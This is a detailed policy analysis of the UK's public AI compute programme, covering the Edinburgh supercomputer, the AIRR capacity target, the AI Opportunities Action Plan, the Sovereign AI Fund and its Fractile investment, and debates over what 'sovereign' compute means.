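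Both parties may have had a point. A chancellor can announce a project that runs beyond the period covered by departments' agreed budgets, leaving a later government to find the rest of the money. The commitment is then genuine, but most of the money does not yet exist. Labour put other priorities ahead of the exascale machine, but it was not cutting science overall. Kyle told peers that November that his department's research budget would rise by 8.5% in real terms (House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2024).

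The government revived the plan in June 2025, committing up to £750 million to a new national supercomputer at Edinburgh. The next month DSIT said that the machine would start operating in 2027 and would rank among the world's top five "of today". DSIT did not promise a full exaflop, and by June 2026 a machine needed one to rank fifth.

The date has also slipped from the review's target of a complete exascale system by 2026. The university's supercomputing centre, EPCC (2026), reported that procurement began at the end of July 2026. It expects to name the winning supplier in early 2027 and open the service in the first quarter of 2028.

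ARCHER2, the existing national supercomputer, was due to close in November 2026. UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder, chose to shut it more than a year before its successor arrives. EPCC's director, Mark Parsons, called the decision inexplicable. Isambard-AI can take only some of ARCHER2's work, because many scientific programs still need rewriting before they can run on GPUs.

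Parsons did find one advantage in the delay. Scientists have used the time to adapt many common programs to European GPU machines, so more of them should work at Edinburgh from the first day. Builders are also raising the computer room's power capacity from 6 to 30 megawatts. The new machine will have 24 megawatts available, almost five times what Isambard-AI uses.

### The target of 420 AI exaflops

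The government's other large commitment is to multiply AIRR's capacity by 20, from 21 AI exaflops in 2025 to 420 by 2030. The target came from the January 2025 AI Opportunities Action Plan. The Compute Roadmap budgeted over £1 billion for it, separate from the money for Edinburgh.

Reaching 420 AI exaflops would take about 109,000 GPUs of the type used in Isambard-AI. The government will need far fewer because newer chips are faster. If they were five times as fast, about 22,000 would be enough. Some of the increase could also come from using less precise numbers. Recent chips can work with 4-bit numbers, which roughly doubles the calculations per second again, and the Roadmap's explanation of an AI exaflop does not specify a precision. A total that mixed 4-bit and 8-bit figures would exaggerate the growth in useful capacity.

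The budget relies on this kind of progress. Isambard-AI cost at least £9.5 million per AI exaflop, counting only the hardware and its data centre. The remaining 399 exaflops have a budget of £1 billion, or about £2.5 million each. The price would have to fall by almost three-quarters between the 2023 Bristol contract and the purchases for 2030, which means halving about twice in six years. That seems achievable, especially if 4-bit figures count, but it leaves less money for electricity and staff, which add another 50% to Isambard-AI's cost.

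*UK public-sector AI compute*, a website that maps the country's public machines, shows 22 of the targeted 420 AI exaflops in place, or about 5%. Isambard-AI supplies 21 of these and Dawn about one. The first addition is due at Cambridge. A government announcement from January 2026, DSIT's *Targeted energy bill support and simpler access to legal guidance among plans* (2026), promised a sixfold increase in supercomputing capacity there. Multiplying Dawn's capacity by six would bring the total to roughly 27 exaflops, still under 7% of the target.

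The government could still meet the target despite a slow start. It planned to spend more each year, reaching over £300 million in 2029, and buying later gets more computing for the money. The Roadmap also proposed renting cloud capacity and sharing the cost of new machines with private companies. Renting would be quicker, but it would give the state less control than owning a machine. Even Isambard-AI took almost two years, so a new supercomputer for 2030 would need a site and a contract by about 2028.

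Meeting the target would help British universities a lot but improve Britain's position in AI only slightly. The same website cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that the large American AI data centres it tracks contain the equivalent of 4.1 million H100s, about 760 times the number in Isambard-AI. Even 420 AI exaflops would be less than 3% of those sites' current capacity, and they will have grown by 2030. DSIT expected demand for compute at the frontier to grow ten-thousandfold by the end of the decade, 500 times the growth it planned for AIRR.

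## The AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Sovereign AI unit

The twentyfold target was the second of 50 recommendations in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). Matt Clifford wrote the plan for Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, who published it on 13 January. Clifford wanted some of the world's leading AI companies to be British, and he treated public supercomputers as one of several things the state could offer them.

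### The argument for national champions

The frontier models of 2024 had used 10,000 times as much training compute as those of 2019, and Clifford expected similar growth by 2029. If progress continued at that rate, AI would be "a dominant factor in economic performance and national security". The people and countries that made decisions about AI systems, including what values the systems reflected, would have enormous influence. Clifford wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker".

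Matt Clifford, who wrote the Action Plan, did not expect investors to fund a British challenger on their own, because the existing companies were too far ahead. He wanted the state to take an active part, as Japan's trade ministry and Singapore's Economic Development Board did in the 1960s.

Clifford called investing in AI an "asymmetric bet". Britain would still gain from better infrastructure and more skilled people if AI progress slowed, and if it continued, a country without a stake would leave the important decisions to others. That is a good reason to invest in computers and training, which keep some value either way, but a weaker one to back particular companies, since most start-ups fail and a foreign buyer may acquire the ones that succeed.

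Clifford listed DeepMind among Britain's "local AI winners", although Google had owned it for a decade. DeepMind has brought Britain jobs and expertise, but Google has the final say over its models. Clifford wanted national champions in large part to give Britain a say in such decisions.

### Sovereign, domestic and international compute

Clifford thought the state needed to own only a small fraction of the compute that Britain used. He divided the supply into three kinds:

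- The public sector owns sovereign compute, allocates it, or both. It lets the government move quickly on national priorities, gives academics and start-ups the means to train models, and keeps critical services running if the market is disrupted.
- Private companies own and run domestic compute in British data centres. It brings jobs and investment, and Clifford thought it would support economic security.
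- International compute is in friendly countries, and British researchers use it through agreements such as EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership.

He expected sovereign compute to be the smallest part, though he gave no formula for the proportions. The money so far fits that expectation. By January 2026 the government had designated five AI Growth Zones, where data centres get easier planning approval and access to power. It credited them with £28.2 billion of investment, 14 times the £2 billion it had committed to public compute.

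The three uses of sovereign compute are hard to combine. A research machine works best when it is nearly always full, but an emergency reserve needs free capacity or a plan for removing other users at short notice. Hospitals and other critical services would also need their software ready to run on the reserve.

The twentyfold target was modest by the assumptions in Clifford's footnotes. He assumed that a pound spent on GPUs in 2030 would buy eight times as much computing, so twenty times the capacity would need only two and a half times the money. He also assumed that compute requirements would grow fourfold every year, or about a thousandfold in five years. Clifford said Britain had to "run to stand still", but the target covers only a little over two years of that growth, so on his figures Britain would fall behind.

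### Recommendation 50

The last recommendation was to create a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, to maximise "the UK's stake in frontier AI". It would invest in companies, set up joint ventures with them and help researchers start new companies. It could also make advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product once it is developed if it meets agreed standards. Clifford wanted the unit to offer companies sites for data centres, valuable public data, help with recruiting from abroad and contact with the security services. In return, Britain would get a share of the profits and some influence over how the companies governed their AI.

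Keir Starmer's government replied the same day in a second document called *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). It agreed to create a "new function" to support national champions and gave four examples of that support: Growth Zones, data, recruitment and links with the security community. The examples did not include direct investment, the first item on Clifford's list.

The unit started small. In its first year, it provided computing time for MACE, a Cambridge model that simulates materials, and £8 million for OpenBind, which is building a dataset for drug discovery. It also expanded a fellowship for AI researchers. These projects are useful, but none is a national champion. The government scheduled the unit's next phase, with up to £500 million in funding, for April 2026, fifteen months after Clifford's report.

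### How the £500 million fund works

James Wise, a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton Capital, chairs the unit, which now presents itself as a venture fund. The Sovereign AI Fund buys shares in British AI start-ups on the same terms as private investors, from their earliest stage through to expansion. It looks for companies in five areas: computing infrastructure, new kinds of AI model, health, scientific discovery, and safety and assurance. It also offers fast-track visas, national datasets, and grants and contracts of up to £10 million.

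The fund's website gives two ranges for the size of an investment: £1 million to £10 million on the main page, and £1 million to £20 million in the site's summary for search engines. The £10 million maximum is the better guide to the standard offer because it appears twice in the main text, including in the description of the offer, though the fund may make exceptions.

Clifford had asked for "concentrated bets" in strategically important areas. At £10 million each, £500 million would pay for 50 investments, and the five areas cover much of the AI industry. Spreading the money makes sense for an early-stage investor, who cannot know which companies will succeed. But £10 million is not enough to build a frontier AI developer, so the kind of champion Clifford described would need most of its money from elsewhere.

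### Grants of a million GPU-hours

Start-ups can also apply for up to 1 million GPU-hours on AIRR. Isambard-AI's 5,448 GPUs would supply about 47.7 million GPU-hours a year if they ran continuously, so a full grant is about 2% of the machine's annual capacity, or 114 GPUs running all year. Given Isambard-AI's lifetime cost of about £300 million, and assuming 80% use, a full grant costs the public roughly £1.3 million to £1.6 million.

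That is a lot of computing time for a young company. Training BLOOM took slightly more than a million GPU-hours on older, slower chips, so a start-up could train a model of that size with a single grant. Matching today's most advanced models would take far more.

The Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports over 200 applications in three months, for more than 67 million GPU-hours in total. That would occupy all of Isambard-AI for about 17 months. The average request was around 335,000 hours, a third of the maximum. The total probably overstates what the companies would pay for, since the compute is free and applicants have little reason to ask for less.

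The fund responded in June 2026 by doubling the AIRR time available to its start-ups. As of April, neither AIRR machine had grown since the full service opened. Unless the government rented more capacity from a cloud company, the extra hours had to come from other users, including the universities. London Economics warned that these new allocations were beginning to strain AIRR's capacity.

### Fractile, a chip company without a chip on sale

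The fund's most prominent investment is in Fractile, a company based in London and Bristol that designs chips for inference, the stage at which a trained model answers questions or carries out tasks. A large language model generates one small piece of text at a time, and for each piece the chip has to fetch huge numbers of values from memory, so the processor often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. Fractile plans to stack the memory directly on top of the processor to shorten the distance data has to travel.

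On 11 November 2026 the government announced that the fund and the British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank, had joined a funding round of over £500 million for Fractile. The round valued the company at more than £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). Fractile's founder, Walter Goodwin, put the round's total at $720 million, according to EconoTimes' *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (2026).

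The fund's share of the round is uncertain. Before the announcement, Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile* repeated a *Telegraph* report that the fund was investing "hundreds of millions of pounds". Even £200 million would be 20 times the fund's stated limit and two-fifths of its original money. The reported figure may have been the total for the round rather than the fund's contribution.

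A £10 million investment would buy at most 0.2% of a company worth £5 billion, giving the government almost no influence. A £200 million investment would buy about 4% and leave the fund heavily dependent on one company. Fractile's valuation had also risen from about $1 billion in May to a reported $7 billion, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Fractile's $720M Series C and the UK bid for AI inference silicon* (2026), so the same money would have bought a stake about seven times as large six months earlier.

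Fractile has no production chip yet and expects to ship its first in 2027. If the chip works, Britain will have a company that designs an important part of AI hardware. Fractile will still need a factory to make the chip, and Nexithon Technologies notes that Britain has almost no leading-edge chip manufacturing. Fractile's other investors include CapitalG, the growth fund of Google's parent company. A foreign company could buy Fractile, as Google bought DeepMind, although ministers can now block takeovers on national security grounds, a power they did not have in its present form at the time of the DeepMind sale.

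### Chips and contracts in 2026

The government made support for chip companies a separate policy on 8 June 2026, at London Tech Week. Starmer presented a sovereign compute strategy for British start-ups, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026). The same day, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, launched the government's £1.1 billion *UK AI Hardware Plan*, which aims to help British companies develop and sell their technology at home, since other countries have often profited from British inventions.

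The largest item is £750 million for a new AI supercomputer, due to join AIRR in 2030. It is separate from Edinburgh's general scientific machine, which has the same budget. ITPro's *UK's AI Hardware Plan welcomed by industry* reported that £400 million of the money was for next-generation chips. That includes a £150 million advance commitment to buy novel chips from British companies, of the kind Clifford had recommended.

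A guaranteed customer may help a chip designer more than a small shareholding does, because it gives other investors evidence of demand. Researchers share the risk, since they will get less computing than the same money would have bought from Nvidia if the new chips are late or hard to program.

The British Business Bank will also invest up to £150 million in a fund for British hardware companies, its largest fund investment to date, according to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. Playground Global, a Silicon Valley investment firm, will run the fund.

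A £100 million procurement scheme followed on 31 August. Its first four competitions are for raising NHS productivity, making AI computing more efficient, connecting AI to defence systems and testing the security of AI agents. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) explains that small companies often miss out on public contracts because they lack the turnover or cash reserves of larger firms. The scheme can pay them in advance, and they keep the intellectual property they create. These terms make the contracts more attractive, but they also allow a company to develop a product with public money and later sell the rights abroad.

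### What changed under Burnham

Burnham abolished DSIT, which had run the unit, within days of taking office in July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moved AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and AISI to the Cabinet Office. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department. The document did not mention Sovereign AI, though the Cabinet Office has since issued the unit's investment announcements, including one in August about another chip start-up.

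The business department published the AIRR evaluation and leads the competition on efficient computing, so responsibility for the machines seems to be separate from responsibility for AI strategy. Ball (2026) wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that experts were divided over the changes. Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that ministers admitted in September that parts of the old department had still not been reassigned.

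The programme survived, with more emphasis on industry and national security. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the *Financial Times* that building AI chips at home was central to the government's plan to reindustrialise Britain, according to The News International's *Britain bets on chips to power its AI ambitions* (2026). In October the chancellor, John Healey, added £60 million to the Sovereign AI Fund.

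### Thirty-eight actions out of 50

A 2026 article in *The Political Quarterly* used the phrase "hyperactive incrementalism" to criticise the delivery of British AI policy. The phrase describes a government that launches many initiatives that each change little. The record since January 2025 gives the criticism some support. The government has produced a unit, a fund, a compute roadmap, a hardware plan, a procurement scheme and a reorganisation of Whitehall. AIRR grew when Isambard-AI fully opened in July 2025, but neither AIRR machine had expanded further by April 2026.

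In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a one-year progress report, Kendall said the government had met 38 of the 50 actions. The report cites the opening of Isambard-AI, the Growth Zones and more than 100 technical staff at AISI.

The completed actions are real achievements, but counting them gives a small task the same weight as a large one. For example, publishing guidelines for public datasets and multiplying AIRR's capacity by 20 each count as one recommendation. The progress report set a deadline of spring 2026 for the sixfold expansion at Cambridge, but the expansion does not yet appear in the public record of AIRR's machines. The government said the next job for the Growth Zones was to move "from designation to delivery".

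Some of the criticism is premature. A data centre takes years to build and a start-up takes longer to become a national champion, so little progress could have been visible after one year. Frequent reorganisation is harder to defend, because long projects need the same people to stay in charge.

### Five meanings of "sovereign"

Clifford's definition covers compute that the public sector owns "and/or" allocates, so capacity rented from an American cloud company can count as sovereign if the government decides who uses it. The government has earmarked up to £250 million to expand AIRR's cloud capacity. Besides ownership and allocation, people use "sovereignty" to refer to where the machine is, whose laws apply to it and who supplies its chips.

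| | Isambard-AI | Privately owned data centre in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A British university | A company, often a foreign one |
| Control over allocation | The government and public bodies | The company, unless a contract reserves capacity for the state |
| Location | Bristol | Britain |
| Legal jurisdiction | British law | British law, plus the law of the owner's home country |
| Supply of chips | American | Usually American |

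Isambard-AI secures the first four, while the private data centre is certain to secure only its location. The location still has some value because British planning, safety and data protection laws apply to the site, and in an emergency Parliament could pass a law giving public services priority. But under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require American companies to hand over data they control, even if they store it abroad. A hospital that keeps its records with an American company in London therefore has less legal protection than the location suggests.

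The government wanted a private partner for the first Growth Zone, at Culham in Oxfordshire, to supply "dedicated public sector computing capacity" within a large commercial data centre. Under such a contract, Britain would get some of the benefits of ownership without paying for the whole building. It would control how the dedicated capacity was used for as long as the owner kept to the contract.

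Neither kind of site secures the supply of chips. The United States controls exports of advanced chips and could stop new sales to Britain. Isambard-AI would then keep running only until it wore out. Fractile and the hardware plan only partly address this weakness while the factories that make the chips are abroad.

### The off switch and the cost of self-sufficiency

*UK Sovereign AI*, a guest article published by the University of Bristol in June 2026, argued for more domestic control, warning that "if you rent your AI from abroad, someone else holds the off switch". It drew this lesson from a recent event in which British companies that had begun building products on a frontier model lost access to it overnight because of a decision in another country. Anthropic objected that it had received little detail and had seen no evidence of a serious flaw.

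This is a strong argument because even a friendly foreign government could, for reasons of its own, leave British companies without a service they need. A sudden withdrawal would do more damage as more of the economy comes to rely on AI.

However, the companies lost access to a model, and another supercomputer would not have restored it. They could have used Isambard-AI to run an open-weight model, which anyone can download and no developer can switch off remotely. That would have helped only if the open model was good enough and the companies had prepared to use it. Protection against a remote shutoff therefore requires usable models as well as computers, and far more inference capacity than AIRR has.

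Full self-sufficiency would mean making chips, machines and models in Britain. The country would spend vast sums copying things it can already buy, and the copies would probably be worse for many years. Businesses that had to use them would fall behind foreign competitors. Clifford strongly wanted British champions, but he still planned for most of the country's compute to be private or foreign.

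Between these positions, a country can choose which dependencies to reduce. The Tony Blair Institute published a paper on British AI infrastructure in July 2025 and followed it in February 2026 with a broader framework called "Control, Steer, Depend". The framework separates what a country should control itself from what it can influence and what it can safely leave to others. Under this framework, Britain might control the computers that handle its most sensitive data, steer private data centres through contracts and planning rules, and depend on foreign factories for most of its chips.

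Narayan said in October that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas", according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The same package included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models, up to twice the government's contribution. Both companies are American, and detecting biological threats is a matter of national security. The arrangement may still be sensible, since the laboratory can start work with the best models available and has two suppliers instead of one.
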